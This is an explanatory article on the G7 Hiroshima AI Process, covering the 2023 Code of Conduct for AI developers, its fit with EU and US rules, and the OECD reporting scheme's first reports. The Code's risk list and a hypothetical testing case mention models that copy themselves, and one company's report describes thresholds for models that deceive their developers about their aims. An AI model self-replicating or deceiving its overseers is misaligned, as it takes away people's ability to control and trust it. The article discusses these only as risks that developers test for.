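# The G7 Hiroshima AI Process: a voluntary code for AI developers and its use in aligning democracies' rules

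## The launch in Hiroshima and the texts of 2023

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) is an effort by the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large industrial democracies, to agree on common guidance for organisations that develop advanced artificial intelligence. The G7 leaders began it at their summit in Hiroshima, Japan, in May 2023. By December their governments had agreed on principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers. A public reporting scheme and a wider group of supporting countries followed in later years. The leaders wanted their countries' ways of governing AI to be compatible, though they accepted from the start that each country would choose its own policy instruments.

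### The G7, the OECD and soft law

The seven G7 states are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part, and the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission attend the leaders' summit. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) calls the EU a "non-enumerated member". The G7 has no founding treaty and cannot make law. Its members decide by consensus, and the presidency rotates each year (Japan in 2023, Italy in 2024). Its influence comes from its members. By Habuka and Socol de la Osa's figures, the seven states produced about 26 percent of the world's GDP in 2023, and most companies that develop advanced AI are based in one of them.

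The G7 relies for staff work on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly wealthy democracies that studies policy and drafts common standards. In May 2019 the OECD's members adopted a recommendation on AI, usually called the OECD AI Principles. It contains five principles for trustworthy AI, on matters such as transparency, safety and accountability, and five recommendations to governments. *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト* (上河辺, 2023), a report for the Japanese digital-economy institute JIPDEC, describes it as the first intergovernmental standard on AI policy. Within weeks the G20, which includes China and India, based its own non-binding AI principles on the OECD's.

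Everything the G7 produced under the HAIP in 2023 is soft law, meaning written rules that states or organisations agree to follow but that no court or regulator enforces. Soft law is quick to agree and easy to revise. It can give a company a sensible checklist, but nothing guarantees that the company will follow it.

### From the summit to the December framework

Japan had already raised AI in the G7 in 2016, when it proposed common guidelines for AI research and development at a ministers' meeting, but there was little urgency. The issue became more pressing with generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or music on request. *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* (Teramura and Iida, 2025), a presentation by two officials of Japan's communications ministry, begins its account of the HAIP with two releases by the American company OpenAI: the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November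 2022 and the stronger model GPT-4 in mid-March 2023. Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023) reported from the summit that artists and writers were accusing developers of taking their work without permission. In the week the leaders met, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate panel that Congress should regulate the technology.

The G7's digital ministers discussed generative AI at Takasaki on 29 and 30 April. On 20 May, the leaders gave it part of one paragraph in a long communiqué, available from the American Presidency Project. They told their ministers to set up a "Hiroshima AI process" through a working group, together with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an initiative of governments and outside experts founded in 2020. They suggested five topics, none of which was a code of conduct: governance, intellectual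 property, transparency, disinformation and foreign manipulation of information, and responsible use.

In the same paragraph, the leaders stressed "interoperability between AI governance frameworks". Different legal systems are interoperable when a company can use the same practice or document to satisfy several of them. The leaders did not set the more ambitious goal of harmonisation, which means making the rules themselves or the conduct they require more alike.

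The working group met on 31 May and again on 5 July. In June Japan sent the members a questionnaire, and the OECD compiled the answers into a stocktaking report, *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published on 7 September. Every respondent named disinformation and the associated manipulation of opinion as a risk of generative AI. Most also named infringement of intellectual property and threats to privacy, according to 上河辺. Canada's privacy commissioner listed these risks in the same order before a parliamentary committee, followed by bias and discrimination, in testimony recorded by openparliament.ca. The benefits the governments listed were higher productivity, innovation and new businesses, better healthcare and help with the climate crisis. Answers from so few governments show their political priorities in the first half of 2023, not how likely or serious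 each harm is.

On the day the report came out, the ministers met by video and committed themselves to a code of conduct for developers. The G7 ministers' statement of 7 September 2023 contains ten draft principles, which were negotiated for seven more weeks. The drafters added an eleventh principle, on data, personal privacy and intellectual property. They extended the first from safety measures "prior to deployment" to the whole life of a system, and added incident reporting to the fourth. They also loosened the wording on recognised technical standards, from "alignment with" them to adopting them "where appropriate".

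The G7 leaders welcomed both finished texts, the principles and the Code of Conduct, in a statement on 30 October 2023, two days before the United Kingdom opened its AI Safety Summit. They called on developers to commit to the Code and gave ministers until the end of the year to complete a wider package. The ministers agreed on that package on 1 December, and the leaders endorsed it on 6 December in a G7 statement (2023) mainly about Ukraine and the Middle East. The work took a little over six months from the order to the finished package, which is fast for eight parties with different legal systems.

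### Four parts, and two lists of principles

The Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework has four parts: the OECD's stocktaking report, the Guiding Principles, the Code of Conduct, and project-based cooperation. The fourth part covers joint work with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. The main example of this work in the G7 ministers' statement of 1 December 2023 is a "Global Challenge" to find and test ways of countering disinformation.

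The Guiding Principles exist in two versions. The October list, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, has eleven items for developers. The December list, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, also covers those who deploy or use AI. It repeats the eleven headings but states that they apply "when and as relevant and appropriate" and that only developers can carry out some of them. It adds a twelfth principle, that AI actors should improve their own and other people's digital literacy and share information about emerging risks.

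The change is smaller than it looks, because the October text had already said that the principles should apply to all AI actors where applicable. The G7 wrote a code only for developers. The twelve principles were its most detailed guidance for a hospital or bank that uses someone else's model.

### The eleven actions of the Code

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* repeats the eleven developer headings almost word for word and expands on each.

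Four of its actions concern risk inside the developer's own operation. Action 1 covers testing and risk reduction. Under Action 2, developers should keep watching for misuse, incidents and new weaknesses after release, and the G7 encourages them to consider paying outsiders who report flaws. Under Action 5, developers should adopt and disclose policies for managing risk and train their staff in them. Action 6 covers security, especially that of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so developers should keep them in a secure environment with limited access and have a programme for detecting insider threats.

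Actions 3, 4 and 7 concern disclosure to outsiders. Action 3 covers public reporting. Action 4 covers sharing information with other companies, governments and researchers, including evaluation reports and information on dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. The drafters did not name an authority to receive such reports, set a deadline or define an incident. Action 7 covers marking AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, so that people can recognise it. The mark should identify the model or service but need not identify the user.

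Actions 8 to 10 go beyond the company's own products to cover safety research, work on problems such as climate, health and education, and international technical standards. Under Action 11, developers are "encouraged" to manage the quality of their training data and to respect privacy and copyright. On data, the Code is weaker than the principles it was meant to spell out. In the October principles, transparency about training datasets "should also be supported", while in the Code it is one of several measures that "could" be appropriate. Some of the weakest wording in the Code covers copyright and privacy, which had been near the top of the governments' own list of concerns.

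Action 1 is the longest and most technical. Developers should test their systems with both internal teams and independent outsiders, using a mix of methods such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The tests should take place in secure environments at several points in the system's life, and especially before release. Developers should also keep track of the datasets, processes and decisions behind a system, so that someone can later trace a fault to its source, and should keep the technical documentation up to date. The G7 then lists the risks that testers should bear in mind:

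- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including for groups that are not states;
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities;
- dangers to health and safety, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harm to individuals and communities, such as bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law;
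- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation;
- a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, field of activity or community.

Weapons and cyber attack come first in the list, while disinformation, the one risk that every government had named in the questionnaire, appears as an example in the sixth entry. The G7 did not call the order a ranking. Still, the first four entries are about what a very capable model might do or help someone do, and they take the Code well beyond the five topics of the May communiqué.

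Under Action 3 of the Code, a developer should publish a transparency report with "meaningful information" for every new significant release. The report should cover, for example, the developer's evaluations for safety, security and human rights, the model's capacities and important limitations, its likely effects on society, and the results of red-teaming. The Code adds this list to the principles, which contain only the general duty to publish. The information should be clear enough for customers and users to interpret the system's output and use it properly.

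### How much the developer decides

The Code uses "should", "are encouraged to" and, repeatedly, "as appropriate" for developers. The word "must" occurs once, in a sentence about states' duties under human rights law. The closest the Code comes to a prohibition, on systems that undermine democratic values or pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights, is also worded as "should not", and nobody is assigned to judge whether a system violates it.

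It is also unclear whom the Code is for. It covers "the most advanced AI systems", which the G7 says include the leading generative systems and foundation models. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The Code sets no threshold for computing power, number of users or test scores. Habuka and Socol de la Osa read this as a wish to keep up with a changing technology, which is plausible, since any number chosen in 2023 would have become outdated quickly. As a result, each company decides for itself whether its model is advanced enough to count. Companies also decide what counts as the "unreasonable risks" that testing should rule out. The OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), a questionnaire on the Code, therefore asks each organisation how it defines them.

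Companies had nothing to sign, although the Code is worded in a few places as if there were signatories. It says that organisations "commit to devote attention" to the listed risks and "commit" to invest in tools that reduce them. A company could endorse the Code by announcing that it did, as the AI company Anthropic did in November 2023. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) quotes Anthropic's statement, which said that the Code would inform its development and deployment practices. The ministers planned a website listing committed organisations and promised proposals for monitoring, but they set no penalty for companies that did not endorse the Code or that endorsed it and ignored it.

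There is a fair defence of the G7's approach. The G7 presented the Code as guidance for the period in which governments were still working out more lasting rules, and as a "living document" open to revision. A stricter text might not have won every member's consent by October, or at all. In *Generative AI*, a report for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Malgieri and Kamath (2023) raise the opposing worry that governments sign "lofty declarations" on AI that can be judged only later, by what people do to implement them.

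A hypothetical case illustrates the latitude. Suppose a company is about to release a new general-purpose model and takes the Code seriously. Under Action 1, its own staff and outside specialists attack the model at several stages of development. They try to get it to give instructions for making a pathogen, see whether it can break into a test network, and check whether it can copy itself to another machine. The company fixes what it can and keeps records of the tests and its decisions. After the launch, under Action 2, it monitors for misuse, gives users a way to report flaws, and logs incidents. Under Action 3, it publishes a report alongside the model describing the tests, their results and the tasks for which the model is unsuitable.

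A company in more of a hurry could do much less. It could decide that self-replication is not an appropriate concern for this model and skip that test. It could give the outside specialists two days, because the Code sets no minimum of time or access. If they found that the model gave some help with weapons, the company could judge the remaining risk reasonable and release the model anyway. It could skip the bounty scheme, which the G7 only encourages it to consider. Its report could describe the testing in general terms and leave out the red-teaming results, which the Code gives as an example of suitable content. Six months later it could issue an upgraded version with no report at all, arguing that the release was not "significant".

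The developer in the example would contradict the Code, though without legal consequence, if it released the model untested, shut out independent testers entirely, ignored misuse after the launch or published nothing about a major new system. Two developers in different G7 countries that avoided all of these could still differ on every choice in the example and both truthfully say that they follow the Code.

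## How one text was meant to fit European law and American voluntary commitments

While G7 members were drafting the Code, they disagreed about whether AI developers needed binding rules. The EU was finishing a law, and the United States was collecting voluntary commitments from companies. The drafters needed wording that would suit both approaches.

### Law in Europe, pledges in America

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021. Negotiators agreed on its content in December 2023, and the EU published it in July 2024. The Act bans some uses of AI and places most of its requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. The early drafts did not cover generative AI, so legislators later added duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks.

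The United States had no comparable law. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and trust. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) summarises them. Eight more companies joined in September. An executive order in October 2023 then required developers to give the federal government certain information about models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences. The federal standards agency NIST had also published voluntary guidance, the AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023.

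Canada's approach was closest to the EU's. Its government had put a bill on "high-impact" AI systems before Parliament and in September 2023 issued a voluntary code to apply while the bill was pending. The United Kingdom left AI to the existing regulators in each sector and published a guide to safety practices for the most capable models. Japan also preferred guidance to law, although in February 2024 its governing party proposed a statute for the most powerful models. For a few months that year, the United States, the EU and Japan all seemed to be heading for new regulation, according to *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

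### From a transatlantic draft to a G7 code

The idea of a code of conduct came from outside the G7. On 31 May 2023, eleven days after the Hiroshima communiqué, American and European ministers met in Luleå, Sweden, as the Trade and Technology Council, a forum the two sides had set up in 2021. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's digital chief, announced there that they would write a voluntary code together. She wanted something in place until European rules took effect, which could take up to three years, as Newsday's *US, Europe working on voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) reported. The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said the code would be open to "all like-minded countries", and Vestager hoped to bring in Canada, the UK, Japan and India, according to The Star's *EU, US to ready voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023). The code was to cover risk audits and transparency, among other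 things, and the two sides planned to present it to the G7 leaders as a joint proposal, according to Inside Privacy's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct* (2023).

In *A Recap of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council Meeting* (Hendrix, 2023), Mark Scott, a Politico reporter who was in Luleå, described the first draft as a two-page note that the European Commission had written by itself. Vestager handed it to the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, over lunch. Scott did not know whether Washington would accept it, and he expected it would be difficult to get the two sides to agree on anything "beyond platitudes."

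In early July, an unnamed official told The Japan Times (2023) that Japan, as chair, was leaning towards rules closer in strictness to the American approach than to the EU's. The newspaper noted that this could weaken the EU's effort to make its rules a global benchmark, including the requirement that companies disclose the copyrighted material they train on. In its July fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House said it intended the company pledges to "support and complement" Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima process.

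Yoichi Iida of Japan's communications ministry chaired the working group that negotiated the principles and the Code, according to his biography at Asia Tech x Singapore. The G7 published draft principles on 13 October, and the Commission gave the public one week to comment on them (Covington 2023). When the leaders endorsed the Code on 30 October, the European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) traced the Commission's work on it to the announcement in Luleå. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, urged developers to "sign and implement" the Code, and the press release promised the first signatories "in the near future", though the Code had no mechanism for companies to sign it. The Code calls for independent testing but never mentions audits, which Vestager had wanted in May. On both points the Code was looser than the Commission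 had led people to expect, though this does not show which government insisted on the change.

### How the wording accommodates both systems

The drafters first agreed on what developers should do and left the legal form open. All the members could accept that developers should test, secure and report on their models, whether by law or by voluntary commitment.

They then tied the actions to a "risk-based approach", a phrase the two sides already used differently. In the AI Act it means legal categories, each with its own duties, while in the NIST framework it means that an organisation finds and manages its own risks. The G7 text calls for measures "commensurate to the risks" but defines no categories, so it fits either meaning.

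The next clause does the most to make the Code acceptable to governments with different rules. It lets jurisdictions take "their own unique approaches to implementing these actions in different ways", so a government can write an action into law, put it in a guideline or leave it to companies without departing from the Code. Such clauses are common in international AI texts. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this one with the guide issued by ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, which promotes interoperability but does not override any member's laws. The G7 leaders repeated the reservation in Italy in 2024, when they promised more effort on interoperability while "recognizing that approaches and policy instruments may vary" (quoted in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, 2026).

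Finally, the Code was a stopgap until governments had written more lasting rules, though it set no deadline for them. This matched what both sides were telling their own publics. Vestager had spoken of bridging a gap, and in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies' pledges were to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The EU could therefore endorse a voluntary text without conceding that voluntary rules were enough, and the United States could endorse it without promising a law.

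### The Code beside the pledges and the Act

Parts of the Code follow the White House commitments very closely, most clearly Action 3, on public reporting. The corresponding American pledge, quoted in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), lists four items for a company's report: safety evaluations, limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. The Code lists the same four in the same order, and both texts contain the phrase "significant limitations in performance that have implications for the domains of appropriate use". The G7 drafters added evaluations of risks to human rights and threats to privacy. They left out the American qualification that companies have to disclose tests for dangerous capabilities only where it is responsible to do so.

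Action 1, on testing, has more mixed origins. In the American pledge, as described in WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), companies commit to internal and external red-teaming for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns such as biology and cyberattacks. The Code covers the same kinds of testing and risks, but also calls for regularly updated technical documentation and for testing before "placement on the market". That last phrase comes from European product law, and the Commission used nearly the same words to describe the scope of the AI Act.

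The security and labelling provisions are similar too. The companies promised the White House they would treat model weights as core intellectual property, and Action 6 says developers should protect against insider threats as they would for their most valuable trade secrets. The American watermarking promise covers audio and visual content, while Action 7 covers AI-generated content in general, where technically feasible.

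The texts differ more in scope. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 made promises only about generative models more powerful than any then available. The companies that signed in September made promises only about models more powerful than their own best model at the time, while the Code has no such threshold.

The AI Act is much more detailed than the Code. Bommasani and colleagues found that it requires information on training data, energy use, model evaluations and risk management, and even on how long development took and how much text a model can process at once. Some of this information goes to the authorities or to companies that build on the model, and some to the public. The Act also requires developers to report adverse events, which the Code leaves to their discretion. The largest difference is that authorities can enforce the Act.

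Article 56 of the EU AI Act requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it encourages codes of practice that help providers of general-purpose models comply. Habuka and Socol de la Osa see this as a chance for the EU to cite the G7 Code formally or borrow its content. Drafters of a code of practice may still depart from the G7 text after considering it.

Bommasani and colleagues also measured the differences. They counted how many of 100 transparency indicators from an index they had built earlier matched a requirement in each of six government policies, as of 1 February 2024. In the table, "inputs" means the data, labour and computing power used to build a model.

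| Policy | Legal force | Inputs | Model | Use and impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (agreed, not yet published) | Binding | 9 | 13 | 8 | 30 |
| US AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (a bill) | Binding if passed | 10 | 7 | 3 | 20 |
| G7 Code of Conduct | Voluntary | 0 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Canadian code | Voluntary | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| White House commitments | Voluntary | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
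| US executive order | Binding | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

By this measure, the Code is the most demanding of the three voluntary texts and scores well above the American pledges it resembles. But it does not cover inputs, including the sources of training data, one of the issues on which The Japan Times had expected Japan and the EU to disagree. The count records only whether a policy mentions a topic, so a vague request scores the same as a precise one. The researchers criticize all six policies for lacking specificity.

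### A "high degree of interoperability"

Habuka and Socol de la Osa reached a more favourable result by a different method. From Canada, the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States, they chose the documents that most resembled the Code in structure and function. They then recorded which section or article of those documents dealt with the same subject as each of the Code's principles. They found matches throughout and concluded that the Code and the G7 members' rules had a "high degree of interoperability".

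That conclusion holds for subject matter, since every G7 government wanted developers to test for risks and disclose limitations. It is weaker evidence that a company could use the same practice to satisfy all of them. Choosing the most similar documents made matches more likely, and the comparison put an enforceable article of the AI Act in the same row as a paragraph of a voluntary code. Japan matched partly because its ministries had copied the Hiroshima principles for advanced systems into their *AI Guidelines for Business* in April 2024.

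The authors are frank about the Code's weaknesses. They write that its lack of specificity limits its practical use, and they propose a long list of additions for a second version. The most important are:

- a shared vocabulary, including criteria for what counts as an "advanced" system;
- a fuller list of risks and a way of sorting systems by how much harm they could do, possibly modelled on the AI Act;
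- standard formats for transparency reports and for sharing incidents;
- common procedures for audits and certification;
- ways for people harmed by AI to obtain a remedy, and rules for governments' own use of it.

They would take much of the content from existing standards, such as NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A glossary or a reporting template should be fairly easy to agree on. American and European officials in the Trade and Technology Council were already working on a list of 65 common terms. Audits, certification and legal remedies would be harder, because they would reopen the question of how much to compel companies, which the clause on different jurisdictions had allowed the G7 to avoid.

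### Whether a text that suits everyone can change anything

The title of *The Illusion of International Consensus*, by Arnold & Porter lawyers Schildkraut and Millar (2024), sums up the main objection to the Code. If the EU and the United States could both endorse it without changing their plans, perhaps they had not agreed on much.

The record up to the end of 2024 largely supports this. The Commission welcomed the Code as "consistent with" an Act it had proposed two years before the Hiroshima summit. The White House commitments came first and supplied some of the Code's wording. Japan did change its guidance to fit, but it had led the process, and its guidelines are also voluntary. *Japan's Hiroshima AI Process* (Ema, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a "third way" between binding European law and the market-driven American model. One of its four authors, Iida, chaired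 the negotiations. In legal force, at least, the Code is like the American pledges, and the EU could accept that because it was getting its own law anyway.

Defenders reply that the Code was never supposed to replace anyone's rules. Callegari and Alaamer, in *Diverging paths to AI governance*, an article for the World Economic Forum, call it an "interoperability layer" that helps different legal systems coexist. Habuka and Socol de la Osa add that soft law can have effects without a statute, for instance when companies write it into contracts or courts consider it in deciding whether a developer was careless. The most concrete benefit would be lower costs, because a company can prepare information once if several governments want it. Bommasani and colleagues found that five of their six policies called for a description of a model's limitations, and five for a description of the steps taken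 to reduce risk.

Their figures also suggest a limit to the saving. Even if all 12 of the Code's items were among the Act's 30, a company that wrote its report for the Code would still have at least 18 to add for the EU. It might do better to start with the European requirements and reuse the answers elsewhere, in which case the Act would do more than the Code to make companies' practices alike. Neither pair of arguments about cost includes a measurement of what any company saved.

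The case for lower costs also depends on regulators being obliged to accept a report written for the G7 in place of their own paperwork, and on a standard reporting form. The Code provided neither in 2023. Without a standard form, two companies could both report under Action 3 and produce documents that were hard to compare.

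## The OECD reporting scheme and its first round, 2024 to January 2026

The Code had no standard reporting form until February 2025, when the OECD introduced a public questionnaire on how companies put the Code into practice. Twenty-five organisations had completed it by the end of the year. Their answers are the fullest public account of how companies apply the Code, but they are self-reported and the OECD did not check them.

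### From monitoring to a questionnaire

The G7 ministers met in Trento on 15 March 2024, under Italy's presidency, and returned to their promise of monitoring. An annex to their declaration, *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*, calls for "tools and mechanisms for monitoring the application of the Code of Conduct". The ministers wanted these tools to make developers more accountable and to help governments "understand the impact and effectiveness" of the Code. The monitoring would cover only organisations that had chosen to commit to the Code.

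At the G7's request, the OECD drafted the questions with advice from a task force of 17 organisations, listed in its *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. Most were companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI, so firms that would later answer the questions helped to shape them. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) describes the OECD's work as "informed by leading AI developers".

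From 9 July to 6 September 2024, 20 organisations tested a draft of the reporting scheme. They came from Canada, Denmark, Germany, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). None came from France, or from Italy, which held the G7 presidency. After the pilot, the OECD planned to build an online form and to compare the draft with other reporting schemes so that companies would not have to supply the same information twice.

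The Reporting Framework opened on 7 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 companies that promised to take part. All of them did by the end of the year, though Amazon's report came out only on 31 October. By the launch, the OECD had dropped its stated aim of finding out whether the Code had any effect. It now aimed only to make companies' measures against risk visible and comparable and to spread good practice.

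### The rules of version 1

The first version of the questionnaire has 39 questions in seven sections. The sections cover identifying and evaluating risks; managing risks and keeping systems secure; public reports on AI systems; governance and incidents; marking AI-generated content; safety research; and work that serves wider human interests. The OECD set no page limit, and organisations could write about one model or the whole company.

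An organisation could report if it came from a member country of the OECD or GPAI, or from another jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's AI recommendation. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, counts 13 countries whose governments had declared support for the HAIP but whose organisations could not report, including Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. The scheme covered a wider range of systems than the Code, which was about "the most advanced" ones. The OECD defined advanced AI systems as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, which describes almost any AI system.

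The OECD required organisations to answer every question and update their answers at least every 12 months, and it published everything they submitted. Its staff checked that the organisation was eligible, that no answer was missing and that the links worked, but they did not assess the substance of the answers. "Not applicable" evidently counted as an answer, since several organisations gave it repeatedly.

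Companies now had a standard form, but regulators were still not required to accept it. The OECD states in its disclaimer that taking part does not amount to compliance or "equivalence with other frameworks".

### The 25 reports of 2025

The OECD's register dates every report. The first, from a very small Romanian firm called MGOIT, appeared on 15 February 2025, and the last of the year, from the Indian IT company Infosys, on 29 December. Published totals vary because people counted at different times. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), lists 17 reports as of 22 April 2025 and omits two small organisations already on the register. The total reached 19 on 23 April, the figure given in *Reporting Framework* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. It was 20 from 28 May, 24 from 18 November and 25 from 29 December.

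Nine of the 25 organisations were Japanese and seven were American. Canada and Germany had two each, and Denmark, India, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. No organisation from France, Italy or the United Kingdom reported. Only four came from the EU, which is a small European sample for a process meant to bring European and American practice closer together.

The organisations that reported also varied widely in size and type. Of the first 24, 18 had at least 250 employees, three were medium-sized and three had fewer than ten employees. They included developers of the most capable models (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), telephone companies, IT service firms, a consultancy and a Korean preparatory school. Meta and Mistral AI had sat on the task force but did not file reports in 2025. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the task force's members had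 done so.

### One question, two answers

In question 1c, the OECD asks how an organisation tests a model or system, for example by red-teaming, to decide whether it is fit to move beyond development. OpenAI and Anthropic published their answers on 15 April 2025.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has several paragraphs on this. The company uses both people and automated methods for red-teaming. Before launching its GPT-4o model, for example, it worked with more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them and had backgrounds in 29 countries. They had access to successive versions of the model for several months. OpenAI also names outside bodies it has worked with, including the American and British AI safety institutes and the independent evaluators METR and Apollo. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025)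 has a single sentence, which refers the reader to the "Internal and External Risk Assessments" section of the company's online Transparency Hub.

The answers indicate that both companies have outsiders assess their models, although Anthropic's does so only through the title of the section. They don't show which company tests more thoroughly. OpenAI's figures describe the testers but not how many hours they worked, what they found or whether any finding delayed the launch. The figures also cover only one model, which OpenAI had already followed with o1 and GPT-4.5. Anthropic's short answer isn't evidence of weaker testing, since the linked page may well contain the detail. But Anthropic can change that page at any time, so the link is a poor record of what the company did in April 2025.

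Comparison is easier on question 1a, about how companies classify risks, because both OpenAI and Google wrote out an answer. OpenAI wrote that a model it rates "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one it rates "Critical" needs them before further development. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes "Critical Capability Levels" for two dangers: misuse by people, and models that deceive their developers about their aims. Both companies tie extra precautions to a model's capabilities, but neither specifies in its answer which capabilities put a model at a given level, so readers cannot tell whose threshold is stricter.

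### What companies described, and for whom

In September 2025 the OECD published its own analysis of the first 20 reports, Perset and Fialho Esposito's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, which compared answers across the seven sections. According to the OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger further safeguards, and many organisations used red-teaming or AI tools to look for weaknesses. Larger technology firms had more advanced evaluation methods and paid more attention to risks to society as a whole. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses mostly put such information in contracts.

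Most organisations told users in their policies or on screen that AI was involved, but only larger firms were trying out watermarks and cryptographic signatures, and few had adopted them. This finding is useful because companies had little to gain from admitting it. Otherwise, the analysis summarises organisations' accounts of their own practices. It was produced by the body that runs the scheme and describes its results as preliminary. A later OECD page, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, gives the impression that the analysis covered all 25 reports, but five were published after it.

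Organisations wrote their reports for different audiences. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 organisations in April and May 2025, for 30 to 45 minutes each. Some wanted to show international bodies that they followed emerging norms, and some hoped to influence regulators. Others had business customers or the general public in mind. Many also valued the exercise internally, because legal, technical and management staff had to work out common answers. Some companies mainly rearranged published material, while others had to collect new information. Several Japanese firms found it hard to explain the exercise to their own departments.

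Seven of the 11 companies were Japanese and four American. The researchers could not arrange interviews with the other eight organisations, which included Anthropic and all the European ones. The interviewees spoke anonymously and in a personal capacity. They had chosen to take part in the scheme, and most had drafted the reports under discussion, so their accounts are more reliable on how the work went than on its value. Ema and Kudo have published with Iida, who chaired the HAIP negotiations.

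For the Brookings study, which drew on a wider group, Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports, held interviews and received 110 responses to a survey of developers, AI users, researchers, officials and public interest groups. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and the study's appendix lists Anthropic's at 10, OpenAI's at 30 and Microsoft's at 60. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten also covered particular models, and one concentrated on a single model. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers of AI.

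Omissions were the more serious problem. Companies described red-teaming and safety evaluations but seldom gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans and trials. This was partly due to the questionnaire's wording, because many questions take the form "Does your organization do X?" and invite a yes followed by general remarks. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that companies under heavy public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than smaller ones and referred readers to their own published policies, even though they had the most to report and the staff to report it.

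Their survey is weaker evidence than their reading of the reports. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the results cannot be generalized to all AI companies or experts. About half of the respondents knew of the framework but not in detail, and awareness is probably lower among people who do not follow such channels. The authors disclose that Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings and that one co-author had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time of publication.

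### Ranking and checking

On 3 June 2025 Ema and her colleagues invited the interviewees, Japanese officials and academics to a meeting at the University of Tokyo, where they presented a set of criteria and a sample ranking of the reports. Some participants objected strongly that ranking would penalize honesty and deter companies, a complaint the OECD also heard. For example, a company that admits it has no watermark could rank below one that writes vaguely about "exploring" the subject.

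Ema and colleagues largely sided with the companies. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, and argue that companies would write their reports to score well. They think companies deserve credit for the act of reporting itself. They consider it essential to check the reports' accuracy, but suggest leaving audits to another mechanism.

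The objection is sound against a single league table, which would put a school and OpenAI on the same scale, but it has much less force against checking particular statements. In question 3a, the OECD asks whether an organisation publishes documents on its systems' abilities and limitations. Anthropic answered that it does so with each model release, and OpenAI that it "typically" does so for significant new releases. Google replied that it "regularly" publishes model cards, which are short documents of this kind. Nine days before Google's report appeared, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, in apparent breach of its promises to the US government and under the G7 Code. Google's answer is not false, but readers would not learn about the missing card from it. Anyone could test all three answers, without ranking the organisations, by comparing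 each model's release date with the date of its documentation.

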